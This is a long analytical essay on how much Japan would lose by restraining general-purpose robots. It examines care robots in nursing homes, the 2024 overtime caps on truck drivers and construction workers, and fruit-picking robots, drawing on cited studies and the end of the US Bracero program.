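The anthropologist James Wright watched a Japanese nursing home try three robots and described the results in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). One robot, Hug, lifted residents out of bed. Staff had to push it from room to room, and it suited only some residents. Within days, most workers had gone back to lifting by hand.

Paro, a robot seal meant to calm people with dementia, was popular. But one woman became so attached to it that she wouldn't eat or sleep without it, and staff had to supervise the seal as well as the residents. Pepper, a small humanoid, led exercise classes. Residents joined in only when a care worker stood next to it and did the exercises too, so each class still needed one worker, who now also had to set up the robot.

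Wright studied one home and machines from the 2010s, which had none of today's AI. A robot that could walk to the next room by itself would remove one of the complaints about Hug, but staff would still have to reassure frightened residents. Reviews of other trials also found that staff have to make time for repairs and explanations. The minutes a robot saves in a trial are therefore an upper estimate unless the trial also counted the minutes spent looking after the robot.

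### Nursing homes that bought robots had more staff

In two studies, overlapping groups of economists examined how staffing changes when a nursing home buys robots, meaning the sensors and aids described above. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) uses 2017 survey answers from 857 Japanese nursing homes. About a quarter of the homes had at least one robot, most often a monitoring system.

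Comparing homes with and without robots could mislead. A home that is desperate for workers may buy robots for that reason, so robots could be associated with low staffing even if they increased it. The economists needed something that made some homes more likely to buy robots but was otherwise unrelated to staffing, so they used subsidies. From 2015 some prefectures paid part of the price of care robots, and by 2017 their plans ranged from no subsidized robots to more than one per nursing home. If the generous prefectures were otherwise like the rest, higher staffing there would reflect the robots.

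In the simple comparison, homes with robots had between 3% and 8% more staff. The subsidy method gave increases of 28% for care workers and 39% for nurses. Managers were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff. All the additional workers were on non-regular contracts, which are more flexible, carry fewer benefits and are often part-time. The number of regular staff may have fallen slightly, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell.

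The 28% is surprisingly large. An average home in the sample had 42 care workers, so it amounts to about 12 more people, apparently because of robots for which the typical subsidy was at most 100,000 yen each. The economists attribute the jump from the simple comparison to the fact that homes with hiring problems were more likely to buy robots. Another possibility is that prefectures with ambitious robot plans also supported their nursing homes in ways the data don't capture. The economists checked for this by comparing the prefectures' labor markets and adjusting for other subsidies, and found no clear differences, but with only 47 prefectures the test isn't very strong.

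The study also counts people instead of hours. If a home replaced its 12 non-regular care workers with 24 people who each worked half as long, its care workforce would appear to grow by 29%, but the residents would get no more care. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that full-time-equivalent staffing might not have changed. Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan’s elder care worker shortage* is less careful and says the researchers could "confidently isolate" the effect.

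The other study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), followed homes over time using original surveys from 2020 to 2022. Employment and retention again rose as homes adopted robots, most clearly for non-regular care workers and monitoring robots. Staff spent more of their effort on tasks that need a human touch. Residents had fewer pressure ulcers (sores from lying or sitting too long), and staff restrained them less often. These results are correlations, and they might arise because better-run homes both buy robots and prevent sores. Sores and restraints also don't cover every harm. For example, a robot that helps a frail person walk also gives her more chances to fall.

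Even with these doubts, neither study supports the fear that care robots displace workers. The sensors look like complements, which make workers more productive or more willing to stay, and hardly like substitutes. Only 3.3% of the homes with monitoring equipment in the health ministry's survey had reduced their night staff. Homes much more often make fewer rounds, or visit a resident in response to a sensor reading.

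### Where the extra workers come from

If sensors make a care home a better place to work, it can attract staff from other homes nearby. Care employers in Japan have about twice as many job openings per applicant as employers in general, so few of the people they hire were out of work. A home can therefore report that its shortage is over after making a neighboring home's shortage worse.

The subsidy study partly avoids this problem because it compares prefectures. If a worker moved between two nursing homes in the same prefecture, one home's staffing would rise and the other's would fall, so the average would stay about the same. But the study covered only nursing homes, and the workers could have come from home-care agencies or day centers.

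Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prefecture has 10,000 care workers in nursing homes and 10,000 in home help and day centers, and that each group needs 11,000. Robots make nursing-home work easier, so 1,000 workers move there from home help and day centers. The nursing homes are now fully staffed, but home help and day centers are 2,000 short, so the prefecture lacks as many workers as before. Some old people who live at home then get fewer visits, and their relatives probably fill in.

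If those 1,000 people had instead been about to leave care for supermarket jobs, the robots would have cut the prefecture's shortage by a third, from 3,000 workers to 2,000. Nationally, care providers lose about 15.7% of their workers a year, or some 340,000 people, though many of them go to another care employer. If better equipment lowered that rate by one percentage point, about 21,500 more people would stay in their jobs. If half of them would otherwise have left the sector, care would keep nearly 11,000 more workers in the first year, a third of the 32,000 that Japan needs to add annually.

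Both studies suggest that technology can help retain care workers, and the link is clearest for monitoring systems. Japan could keep this benefit even with restraints in place, since a bed sensor is not a general-purpose robot.

### What looser staffing rules could save

A care home can use technology to run with fewer staff only if the law allows it. Japanese nursing homes must have at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents. Since 2024, some homes have been allowed 0.9 for every three. The exception covers only "designated facilities", mostly private retirement homes with care, that use several kinds of technology, including monitoring equipment. They must also divide work sensibly between staff and first spend at least three months at normal staffing while collecting data to show that care hasn't suffered.

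Lowering the staffing requirement from 1 to 0.9 reduces the number of required staff by 10%. If the same reduction applied to all 2.72 million care workers Japan expects to need in 2040, the country would need 272,000 fewer, which would close 48% of the gap.

The actual saving would be far below that, because the legal minimum doesn't determine staffing in most homes. Designated facilities have one worker for every 2.6 residents on average, so a typical one with 60 residents employs about 23 care staff. The law requires 20, and lowering the requirement to 18 wouldn't by itself enable the facility to manage with five fewer. Special nursing homes have one worker for every two residents. The legal ratio doesn't apply to home helpers, who visit one person at a time.

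By mid-January 2026, only 27 of about 6,000 designated homes had registered to use the exception. When the ministry asked others why they hadn't, 39% said it was difficult to use several technologies, and nearly as many said they had no plans to run with so few staff.

Seven of the homes that tried it reported an average of 0.90 staff on this measure, compared with about 1.15 at the average designated facility. Staff at the homes that reported their hours worked 1.3 hours of overtime a month, compared with 4.7 at homes that receive the ministry's technology bonus. One home split its 16-hour night shift so that workers could nap, though its managers found the new rota hard to fill and some staff disliked the change. A handful of volunteer homes can't show what would happen if thousands of ordinary homes did the same, but their results suggest that a well-organized home can reduce staffing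 by more than 10% without using robots with arms.

The health ministry is counting on such savings and wants care providers to cut working time by at least 20% by 2040. A 20% cut would reduce the number of care workers Japan needs from 2.72 million to about 2.18 million, slightly more than it had in 2022. The projected shortage of 570,000 therefore assumes that the ministry's productivity plan saves no working time.

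The tools now in use won't meet that target by themselves. The time savings in trials of night sensors, records software and toileting sensors add up to 26 minutes, or 5% of an eight-hour shift, and may overlap. The target requires 96 minutes. Reorganizing the work and improving AI software could save more time, and restraint on robots wouldn't prevent either.

The ministry wants the staffing ratio in the three main kinds of care home to change by 1.3% by 2026, 8.1% by 2029 and 33.2% by 2040. About three-quarters of the change would therefore have to come after 2029, when the ministries expect robots to become able to lift and bathe people. If the ratio is residents per worker, a 33.2% rise would let homes care for the same number of residents with a quarter fewer staff.

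### A robot that could lift and wash people

Lifting and washing people is hard for a robot because the body it handles is fragile, wet and different every time, and the person may resist. According to the health ministry, robots that do this work would have to operate safely in hot, humid bathrooms and preserve the dignity of someone being changed. Before care homes can rely on them, lawmakers must settle who is responsible if a robot injures a resident. Homes must also be able to afford the robots, and they can't charge residents more to pay for them because the state fixes the fees for care.

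How much staff time such a robot would save depends mostly on whether staff could leave it alone with a resident. Assume that lifting, washing, dressing and toileting take 40% of care workers' time, and that by 2040 a robot could do half of this work unaided. Both shares, like the others below, are guesses to show the scale.

- **Everywhere:** If the robots worked in private houses as well as in care homes, they would save 20% of all hours, or about 544,000 posts. That is almost the whole gap.
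- **Care homes only:** Private houses have narrow corridors and steps, and nobody would keep a robot busy all day in one of them. If half of all care workers are in residential homes, the saving falls to about 272,000.
- **Care homes only, with a worker present:** The robot then saves time only where a job now takes two people. If that came to 3% of hours, it would save about 40,000 posts.

The first and last of these differ by a factor of more than 13, and current evidence doesn't show which is closest to the truth. Wright's account of Pepper, a robot that needed a care worker beside it, is a reason to take the smallest seriously. Even a robot limited to the last case might help with the shortage, because back pain is a common reason for leaving care work. In a health ministry survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 14.3% of people who had quit mentioned it.

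For the targeted 700,000 care robots to replace 570,000 workers, each would have to do about 0.8 of a full-time job, or 33 hours of human work a week. A robot could be slower than a person because it can also work at night. At a third of a person's speed, it would have to run for about 98 of the 168 hours in a week. That schedule would suit laundry, which can wait until night, better than care, since most residents want to get up, eat and use the toilet at about the same times. A home would need enough robots or people for the busiest hour of the morning.

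In research that Eggleston and colleagues review, nursing staff were fairly open to using robots for heavy lifting and chores, but more worried about robots that bathe, feed or comfort people. Some residents may prefer being washed by a machine to being washed by a stranger. But if enough residents insist on a person, even a robot that works perfectly would save less labor than it could, and a society that restrains robots would give up less.

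Until about 2030, a limit on general-purpose robots would therefore deprive old people in Japan of very little care. It would stop some robots from serving meals and folding laundry, but assistants can also do this work where homes can hire them. In 2040, the loss could range from the equivalent of about 40,000 posts to nearly the entire official gap. It would probably be larger relative to the workforce in South Korea, where the number of caregivers is due to start falling in the mid-2030s. Filling those posts is also worth more than the wages if otherwise someone would go unwashed or a daughter would give up her job.

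## What happened when Japan capped overtime for truckers and builders?

In April 2024 Japan's government limited truck drivers to 960 hours of overtime a year and construction workers to 720. Both industries already had trouble finding staff, and neither had general-purpose robots to make up the lost hours. The caps are a rough test of how an aging economy adjusts to a sudden loss of labor using only people, ordinary machines and higher prices.

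### The caps and the forecast

Most Japanese employers had faced overtime limits since 2019 or 2020, but parliament gave a few industries until 2024 to prepare. Builders may work up to 720 hours of overtime a year if their employer has a special agreement with the workforce. The normal limit is 45 hours a month, and even with an agreement, overtime and holiday work must total less than 100 hours in any month, according to News On Japan's *Japan's Revised Labor Guidelines Focus on Workers' Health* (2026).

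The drivers' overtime limit averages 80 hours a month, or 960 a year. A separate rule limits their time on duty, including breaks and waiting, and the government cut that maximum from 3,516 hours a year to 3,300 in principle. Asia News Network's *New overtime restrictions loom over Japan’s logistics industry* reported that before the change, about 30% of the trucking firms in an industry survey had drivers who worked more than 960 hours of overtime a year. Among long-distance carriers the share was about half, so the cap mattered most on the longest routes.

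The NX research institute had estimated that without countermeasures, trucks would fall 14.2% (400 million tons) short of the capacity needed in fiscal 2024 (the year to March 2025) and 34.1% (940 million tons) short in fiscal 2030. Hojo (2025), in *What Happened to Truck Freight in Fiscal 2024?*, illustrated the gaps with a truck that used to come five days a week but would come on four days in 2024 and three in 2030. Both estimates assumed that trucks would need to carry as much freight as in fiscal 2019, before the pandemic, an assumption that turned out to matter a great deal.

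### Why the trucks got through

Japan avoided major disruption in fiscal 2024, though some carriers restricted what they would accept, according to the transport ministry's *Comprehensive Logistics Policy Outline* (2026). Hojo, of the Japan Institute of Logistics Systems (JILS), an industry association, gives two reasons. Trucking firms had about 2.5 billion tons to carry, some 300 million less than in 2019, so the expected capacity shortfall shrank from 400 million tons to 100 million. Trucks' load factor, the freight they moved as a share of what they could have moved if full on every kilometer, also rose from 37.8% to 41.3%. Hojo estimates that this added the equivalent of about 250 million tons of capacity, more than enough to cover the remaining shortfall.

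Both changes began before the cap. Nearly all of the drop in freight came in the first year of the pandemic. The load factor had reached 40.0% in fiscal 2023, so 2.2 points of its 3.5-point rise came before the cap, though some firms may have been preparing for it.

The Cabinet Secretariat's March 2025 report, *Progress on the Government's Medium- to Long-Term Plan for Fiscal 2030*, compares what each measure was planned to contribute with what officials estimate it achieved. The figures are percentage points of the truck capacity needed in fiscal 2024.

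| Measure | Planned | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller trucks, including shared and return loads | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| Less waiting and loading time, including use of pallets | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Fewer repeat deliveries to homes | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Rail and ships | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Higher speed limit for trucks on expressways | not planned | 1.4 |
| Changes in freight volume and other factors | not planned | 1.4 |
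| **Total** | **14.5** | **13.6** |

Hojo thinks the fall in freight removed three-quarters of the forecast gap, while the officials attribute 1.4 points to it. Their paper doesn't explain why a 12% fall in tonnage contributed so little, and they may have offset it against a loss of capacity elsewhere. If Hojo is closer to the truth, Japan's success is weaker evidence of how well firms can adjust, because much of the expected shortage had disappeared before the cap began.

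The figure for rail and ships is probably too high, since officials based it on volumes from fiscal 2022. The ministry's latest counts are 16.4 billion ton-kilometers by rail in fiscal 2024 and 37.1 billion by sea in fiscal 2023. Their total is slightly below that of 2019. Natural disasters repeatedly interrupted rail service, and some shippers lost confidence in it.

The biggest disappointment was that drivers still spent about three hours a trip waiting and loading in 2024, as they had in 2020. Their time on duty fell by about 40 minutes a trip over those years, but *The Logistics 2024 Problem* (Kojima, 2026) shows that the saving came from driving time. Driving fell by about 50 minutes a trip, while waiting and loading fell by only one minute. Firms met the new limits by driving less or by paying to use faster roads, which cut the part of the day in which a truck earns money.

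The official estimate does not count relay driving separately. In relay driving, two drivers each cover half of a long route so that both can sleep at home. JILS thinks long routes into Kyushu, Japan's southwestern main island, are hard to serve partly because of a lack of relay depots. Pallets, which let a forklift move many boxes at once, should have shortened loading, and they may be starting to do so. In March 2026, 34.8% of logistics firms told JILS that loading at the point of departure had become quicker, up from 20.0% a year earlier.

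### Later deliveries and refused loads

Tonnage doesn't measure whether goods arrived on time. JILS's *Survey on the Effects and Current State of the Logistics 2024 Problem* (2026) reports 299 firms' answers about fiscal 2025, the second year of the cap. Most manufacturers and distributors said they could still ship their goods, but 46.0% of logistics firms said shipping had become harder.

Only 23.4% of the 214 firms that ship or receive goods went the whole year without a late shipment, goods left behind or a carrier's refusal. About half had such trouble a few times a year, and nearly 70% at times accepted slower or less frequent deliveries. Of the logistics firms surveyed, 61.2% turned work away because they lacked trucks or staff. JILS suspects that shippers have lowered their standard for what counts as "still able to ship". The respondents were mostly large companies on industry mailing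 lists, so the survey may miss the worst trouble among small rural firms.

December was the hardest month, as it had been in the 2025 edition of the survey. Long distances made things worse. A driver who hauled fish 1,000 kilometers from Oita to Tokyo told AFP that he used to drive as long as he could before taking a break, but now had to stop and rest (The Japan Times, 2024). Trucks from Hokkaido, the northern island, have to take a ferry because the only tunnel to the mainland is for trains, and the ferry adds time and expense (The Japan Times, 2025).

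Smaller firms adjusted mostly by asking for fewer deliveries. In the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *July 2026 Survey Results*, 31.5% of firms had acted to make their logistics more efficient or planned to. The most common step, at 41.2%, was ordering less often or allowing more time for delivery. A delay of a couple of days may matter little for many goods, but it could matter more for fresh fish.

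Hojo warns that all of these figures would miss one kind of loss. A manufacturer that expected not to find a truck might have cut its planned production in advance, and the freight it never shipped would look like a fall in demand. He doesn't test for this in his estimate.

### Hours, pay and prices

Drivers' hours fell surprisingly little. Drivers of large trucks worked 2,484 hours in 2024, 2% fewer than the 2,532 they worked in 2020, according to the transport ministry. The average Japanese employee worked 2,052. Transport and postal workers' hours fell by 38.4 per person in fiscal 2024, also only about 2%. *Japan's Working Hours at Record Low in Fiscal 2024* identifies this as the largest fall of any major industry.

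Before the cap, drivers feared losing the overtime pay they relied on, and one with two decades of experience told Reuters he was thinking of quitting (Malay Mail, 2023). Average annual pay instead rose between 2020 and 2024, by 8% to 4.92 million yen for drivers of large trucks and by 4% to 4.37 million yen for drivers of smaller trucks. Consumer prices rose by about 8% over the same period, so only the drivers of large trucks roughly kept pace with inflation. The government had hoped that shorter hours would attract young people, but the share of trucking workers under 30 fell slightly, from 10.3% to 10.1%.

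Three-quarters of the shippers in JILS's 2026 survey said their transport costs had risen in fiscal 2025, most of them by around 10%. The increase looks smaller in Bank of Japan figures. The prices that firms charge one another for transport and postal services rose 2.0% in the year to October 2025, after 3.6% in September, according to Inoue's *Japan Oct Services PPI Rises 2.7% Vs. Sept +3.1%*. The bank's index also covers services other than trucking, and JILS gave respondents only broad bands, so a rise of 6% might have been recorded as "around 10%".

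Separately, by June 2028 the government will forbid carriers to charge less than an officially set cost, which could raise freight prices sharply, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geplante Mindestpreise könnten die Frachtkosten in Japan stark erhöhen*.

Bankruptcies blamed on labor shortages reached a record 441 in fiscal 2025, 1.3 times the previous year's number. Construction and road freight were among the industries where the trend was clearest, according to Washinmura's *Labor Shortage Bankruptcies Reach 441, Up 1.3x from Previous Year* (2026). Even if all 441 had been trucking companies, they would have made up less than 1% of the 62,383 in Japan.

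Tokyo Shoko Research, a credit research firm, counted 237 such failures in the first half of 2026, out of 5,346 in total, and many of the businesses blamed soaring labor costs (Jiji Press, *Japan Jan.-June Biz Failures Top 5,000 for 1st Time in 12 Yrs*, 2026). Perhaps workers were available to those firms, but the firms couldn't afford them. When such a firm closes, its drivers can move to a competitor that pays more, and the country may lose little capacity.

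The government has kept the caps but eased its guidance to employers on overtime. Labor inspectors used to tell employers to keep overtime within 45 hours a month, even if an agreement allowed more. Since September 2026 they have focused on whether employers protect workers' health. The change was partly a response to labor shortages, and critics fear a return to overwork, according to The Straits Times' *Japan to relax overtime regulation under workaholic PM Sanae Takaichi* (2026).

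### Dearer and later buildings

The effect on construction is harder to isolate because costs were climbing well before the cap. Contractors estimated that building materials cost about a third more in early 2025 than in January 2021. Labor costs followed, with the daily wage rates that the government uses to price public works rising 5.9% in March 2024 and 6.0% a year later. Prices for construction work were still rising at the end of 2025, according to Bank of Japan data reported in Reuters' *Japan’s leading indicator of service inflation hits 2.6% in December* (2026). The Daiwa Institute of Research lists construction and transport among the industries most exposed to both purchasing and labor costs.

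Some construction projects stopped. A plan to replace Nakano Sunplaza, a Tokyo concert hall, collapsed in 2025 after the developer raised its cost estimate by more than 90 billion yen. The owner of the TOC Building, also in Tokyo, emptied it for demolition in 2024, then reopened it and put off rebuilding until about 2033. Materials and labor had both become more expensive, so neither case isolates the effect of shorter hours.

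Unlike food deliveries, a new building can usually wait. A shortage of builders therefore tends to keep old buildings in use for longer, a loss that is easy to overlook. If robots could one day speed up construction, much of the industry's loss from restraining them would take the same form.

### Driverless trucks and automated building machines

In March 2026 Japan was still testing trucks that can drive on expressways with nobody aboard, while companies in the United States and China already ran them commercially. The tests began in March 2025 on about 100 kilometers of the Shin-Tomei Expressway, where driverless vehicles have a priority lane late at night. The transport ministry wants such trucks in service as early as possible from 2026 and plans to support them on a further 40 kilometers of the Tohoku Expressway, but gives no target for the number of trucks. T2, a Japanese startup, began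 paid long-distance runs with a driver on board in July 2025 and aimed to remove the driver in fiscal 2027.

One person could eventually monitor several self-driving trucks at once, which would save far more labor than relay driving. But the trucks cost much more than ordinary ones, and they still need a way to get from the expressway to the warehouse.

The government does have a labor-saving target for building sites. The transport ministry's i-Construction 2.0 plan, published in April 2024, aims to cut the number of workers needed on sites by at least 30% between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2040. The ministry equates this with a 50% rise in output per worker, although producing the same output with 30% fewer people would raise it by about 43%.

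The clearest example of such automation is the Naruse Dam in northern Japan, where the contractor Kajima has had a handful of people supervise as many as 14 self-driving dump trucks, bulldozers and rollers. Remotely driven excavators are different because each still needs an operator. A dam suits automation well because the machines repeat the same few movements over a large area that the contractor can close to people. A robot with arms would have more to add in a different kind of work, such as fitting pipes and ceilings in an apartment block.

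In freight, a law restraining general-purpose robots would mainly affect loading, unloading and warehouse work, which account for most of the 1.6 million logistics robots that Japan wants by 2040. In construction, it would affect the carrying, fitting and finishing done after the heavy machines leave. It would not restrict driverless trucks or self-driving bulldozers, since each does one job.

### From shorter hours to missing robots

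The caps cut drivers' working time by about 2%, and Japan's aging will cut it by much more. The ministry expects truck capacity to fall by 10% to 15% from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2030 if nobody acts. A law restraining general-purpose robots would apply while that decline continued.

Firms also used slack in 2024 that they can't use again. Hojo calculated that if freight stayed at its 2024 level, closing the original 2030 gap through fuller trucks alone would take a load factor of 61%, which he considers hard to achieve. Progress may already be slowing. In JILS's surveys, the share of firms whose departing trucks were fuller than the year before fell from 28.0% to 21.7%.

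On the other hand, the caps took away hours that businesses depended on, while restraining robots would withhold machines they don't yet have. Owners would have years to adapt, for example by building relay depots or redesigning their packaging. They might also act more slowly, because they would face no single deadline.

The original forecast shows why large shortage figures should be treated with caution. The ministry's *Response to the Capacity Shortage Expected in Fiscal 2030* now projects that trucking capacity will fall about 7% short that year in the average case and 25% in the worst, instead of 34%. Lower demand explains much of the change. An estimate of the cost of banning robots made in 2023 using the 34% figure would probably have been too high for fiscal 2030, even before accounting for how firms could adjust.

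The ministry's new plan would add 25.7 points of capacity by fiscal 2030, enough to cover even the worst case, and it doesn't depend on general-purpose robots. But the largest contribution, 7.5 points, is supposed to come from shorter waiting and loading, a measure that added nothing in 2024. That goal is equivalent to saving an hour on half of all trips. Proportionally, saving an hour on every trip would add about 15 points.

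Robots that load trucks might save some of that hour, and that is probably the most that Japanese freight could lose from restraint in the early 2030s. They couldn't save all of it, because a driver who waits two hours for a free loading bay would wait just as long with a robot in the warehouse. Firms told JILS that the main obstacles were trade customs, the wishes of receiving companies, and a preference for short-term savings. With or without robots, a receiving company that had to pay for the driver's two hours would have a reason to shorten them.

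## What would farms lose without better robots?

Nearly 70% of Japan's farmers are 65 or older. The agriculture ministry, MAFF, counted 1.036 million core farm workers (people whose main job is working on their own farm) in its 2025 census, down from 2.4 million in 2000. Their average age fell from 67.8 to 67.7 in five years, but every age group shrank, with the under-50s shrinking most slowly. By 2026 the total had fallen to 986,600, according to *Japan’s Agricultural Workforce Drops Below 1 Million*.

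Other aging economies count their farmers differently, so the figures below are only roughly comparable. South Korea's figures come from Asia Business Daily's *Half of the Farming Population Is Aged 65 or Older*, the European Union's from Eurostat, and China's from its national farm census.

| Economy | Whom the count covers | Number | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2025 | People whose main job is their own farm | 1.04 million | 70% are 65 or over |
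| South Korea, 2023 | Everyone in a farming household | 2.09 million | More than half are 65 or over |
| European Union, 2020 | Farm managers | 9.1 million | A third are 65 or over |
| China, 2016 | Everyone who works in farming, including part-timers | 314 million | A third are 55 or over |

Farms also hire people from abroad. Japan had 64,826 foreign farm workers in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2016. That is about 12% of the 540,000 people Japanese farms employ, though the two numbers come from different surveys. Germany relies on migrants more heavily. Its 2020 farm census counted about 275,000 seasonal workers, most of them from eastern Europe, among 938,000 people working on farms. Their share of harvest work must be higher than their share of the workforce, because most of them come for the harvest.

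When Germany briefly barred seasonal workers from entering during the pandemic, recruitment websites and financial incentives attracted few local people to farm work, according to *Seasonal workers wanted! Germany's seasonal labour migration regime and the COVID-19 pandemic*. But local people had only a few weeks' notice, and they might respond differently to several years of higher pay.

### Why people still pick fruit

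A combine harvester can cut a whole wheat field in one pass because the plants ripen together, the grain is hard, and nobody needs the plants afterwards. An apple tree has to bear fruit again next year. Its apples may ripen at different times, and a bruise can lower their grade. Machines that shake the tree and catch the falling fruit therefore don't suit apples sold fresh. They do suit cider apples, because bruises hardly matter on fruit that will soon be pressed, and machines harvest much of Europe's cider crop.

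Soft fruit and many vegetables are harder still, because a picker has to find each one among the leaves and judge whether it is ripe. Pruning takes similar judgment about which branch to cut. On hillsides, narrow terraces have no room for a large combine, and somebody still has to cut the grass on the banks between them. Farms are also small. Japanese farms outside Hokkaido average 2.7 hectares, and 58.7% of the farms that sell rice grow it on less than one hectare.

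Robotic fruit picking was first demonstrated almost 40 years ago, according to *Mechanization Efforts in Fruit Harvesting* (Vougioukas, Karkee and colleagues, *Choices*, 2025). Growers have good reason to want robotic picking, since a short harvest delay lowers the fruit's value, and with a long one they can lose the crop. Yet they still pick by hand, which suggests the hard part is making robots pick fast enough, cheaply enough and without damaging the fruit.

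### An apple every five seconds

*A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the better-tested machines. A tractor pulls it through the orchard on a trailer. It has two arms, one above the other, each a hollow tube with a soft silicone cup at the end. A vacuum pump holds the apple against the cup while the arm twists it off the stem.

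In two commercial orchards in Washington State in 2025, the robot's two arms picked an apple in 80.0% of 1,738 attempts, averaging 7.53 seconds per attempt. If both arms worked constantly, the robot would pick one apple every 4.7 seconds. *Advancement and Field Evaluation of a Dual-arm Apple Harvesting Robot* (2025) reports that the team's previous version took 5.97 seconds per attempt, successful or not. After the 2025 trials, 91.2% of the apples still met the top US grade, and 2.4% to 4.9% had bruises.

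A person who fills one standard 925-pound bin an hour with 200-gram apples would pick one every 1.7 seconds, nearly three times the robot's speed. The robot's developers hope to cut its time to between two and three seconds per apple, according to FreshFruitPortal's *USDA's next-gen apple robot targets 80 percent picking rate*.

The robot would pick less than 80% of the crop, because the 80% success rate counts only the apples it attempts, and it never attempts some that are behind leaves or out of reach. Someone has to go round afterwards and pick the rest.

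Robots for other crops range from fairly close to human speed to much slower. The gripper in *CLASP* (2026), tested without the robot's navigation and vision, picked 32 blueberries a minute. A person picked 55, and fewer of them were unripe. The robot in *Vision-guided Autonomous Dual-arm Extraction Robot for Bell Pepper Harvesting* (2026) took about 69 seconds a pepper and succeeded in 30 of 47 attempts on artificial plants indoors.

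Working through the night suits few care tasks, but it could help a slow picking robot. *A Strawberry Harvesting Tool with Minimal Footprint* (2025) cites a human picking time of as little as 1.2 seconds per strawberry, a pace people can keep up for at most four hours. A robot that took six seconds and ran for 20 hours would pick the same 12,000 strawberries. This comparison favors the robot, because people keep working after their fastest four hours. The robot in *Vision-Based Early Fault Diagnosis and Self-Recovery for Strawberry Harvesting Robots* (2026) took 10.8 seconds, so in 20 hours it would pick only a little over half as many.

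### The wage at which a robot pays

*Economic viability of robotic fruit harvesters to reduce large seasonal labor demands* (Charlton, Devadoss and colleagues, 2025) compares the profits of a Washington apple grower who picks by hand with those of one who uses a robot for 60% of the crop and people for the rest. The two would earn the same if the robot cost $248.42 per acre a year. Washington State University (2025) puts that at about $10,000 a year for a 40.5-acre orchard, or a purchase price of about $79,000. The robot is a worse investment for Honeycrisp apples, which bruise easily.

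The break-even price of a robot is very sensitive to wages. If wages rose by 25%, the grower could afford a robot that cost 127% more. Assuming the relationship is linear, each 1% rise in wages adds about 5% to the break-even price. A robot at twice the current break-even price would be worth buying if wages rose by 20%, and one at three times that price would be worth buying if they rose by 39%. If wages fell by 20%, the robot wouldn't be worth using even if it were free.

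But Charlton and colleagues assumed the performance that engineers expect prototypes to reach. At the speeds in the 2025 trials, picking by robot would cost more than picking by hand. An American grower who brings in a worker from Mexico on a farm visa pays about $4.50 an hour in fixed costs on top of the wage. At a wage of $20, picking by hand costs $24.50 an hour, or about 6 cents a kilogram. The robot picks about 153 kilograms an hour. If it costs $10 an hour to own (the $10,000 a year spread over 1,000 hours of harvest) and needs one worker at the same $24.50 an hour to watch it, picking costs about 23 cents a kilogram.

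Higher wages wouldn't close that gap, because the person watching the robot would get the raise too. The robot can pay for itself only if one person oversees several machines. At 4.7 seconds an apple, it does 36% of a person's work. If one person oversees ten robots, each robot takes 10% of that person's time, which leaves a net saving of 26% of a worker's labor. That saving covers the robot's $10 an hour once a worker costs about $38 an hour. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

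| Time per apple | One person per robot | One person per 3 robots | One person per 10 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 seconds (2025 trials) | Never pays | Over $300 an hour | $38 an hour |
| 2.5 seconds (developers' aim) | Never pays | $28 an hour | $17 an hour |

These sums leave out bruised fruit, the tractor driver, and the extra time people need to find apples the robot missed, so the true thresholds are higher. Still, at the speed the developers are aiming for, the robot would break even at or just above what American growers spend now. Tummers (2026), in *Evaluation Report*, calculated that in a Dutch test, picking with Munckhof's apple robot cost less per kilogram in 2025 than in 2024, but still more than picking by hand.

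### When American growers lost their Mexican workers

A country without robots ready to replace farm workers might expect farm pay to rise sharply when those workers leave. The end of the Bracero program in the United States was a test of this. The program began in 1942 and brought Mexican men to American farms for seasonal work. The government ended it in 1964 to improve pay and conditions for American farm workers, and growers lost almost half a million braceros.

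Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, studied what happened to farm work after the United States ended the bracero program for Mexican guest workers in 1964. They compared states whose farms had relied heavily on braceros with states that had used few or none, before and after the change. If losing the braceros raised wages, pay should have risen faster in the states that had relied on them. The study found no sign that it did, or that more Americans took farm jobs.

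The study's failure to find an effect on wages doesn't show there was none. However, an earlier version, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), also ruled out a wage rise as large as standard theory predicts if growers keep the same machines and methods. The comparison might still miss a nationwide rise, for instance if growers in every state competed for the same workers.

Their explanation is that growers came to need fewer workers. In California, machines picked only a few percent of canning tomatoes in 1964 and nearly all of them by the end of the decade. Engineers had already built the harvester, and plant breeders had developed a tomato tough enough to be picked by it. Growers of crops that had no such machine, such as asparagus and strawberries, tended to plant less of them and switch to other crops.

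If a country short of farm workers restrained robots, its growers couldn't mechanize the harvest of any crop that only a robot could pick. They would have to pay more, change crops or give up. Wages would probably rise more than they did after the US ended the bracero guest-worker program in 1964, which would be good for the remaining pickers, and the country would grow less fruit. But the tomato harvester that growers adopted in the 1960s was a single-purpose machine, and a law on general-purpose robots wouldn't have covered it. Farms would respond much as they did then unless the law also stopped machines like that.

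The Bracero case is a poor guide to Japan in one respect. The growers who lost their braceros still had their land and good reason to farm it, but in Japan the farm owners themselves are leaving. Fewer than 30% of Japanese farms have found a successor to take over within five years.

### Prices, land and villages

Restraining robots would have little effect on the price shoppers pay for apples. If hand picking costs 6 cents a kilogram and apples sell for $3, doubling pickers' pay would raise the price by about 2%. If robots could eventually halve the cost of picking, the saving across the 4.65 million tons of apples the United States grows in a year would be about $140 million, or some 40 cents per American.

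Growers are more exposed because they can't easily raise prices when shops can buy from countries with cheaper workers. Labor makes up about 54% of the variable costs of American apples. If growers gave up, imports would keep shops supplied, and the loss would fall on orchard owners and on any government that wants its country to feed itself. Even a ban on robots that bound every country would not remove this disadvantage, because it would do the least harm where labor is cheap.

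Abandoned land is a bigger worry in Japan, where the 2025 census revived fears about it (CGTN, 2025). But so far, the remaining farms have taken over much of the land that others leave. Between 2025 and 2026, the number of farms fell by 4.4% while the average farm grew by 5.6%, so the total area farmed hardly changed. One year's figures aren't conclusive, and the average doesn't show where the land is. Large-scale farmers prefer flat fields that suit their tractors. Steep terraces are the most likely to be abandoned, and a robot that could work on them might keep some in use.

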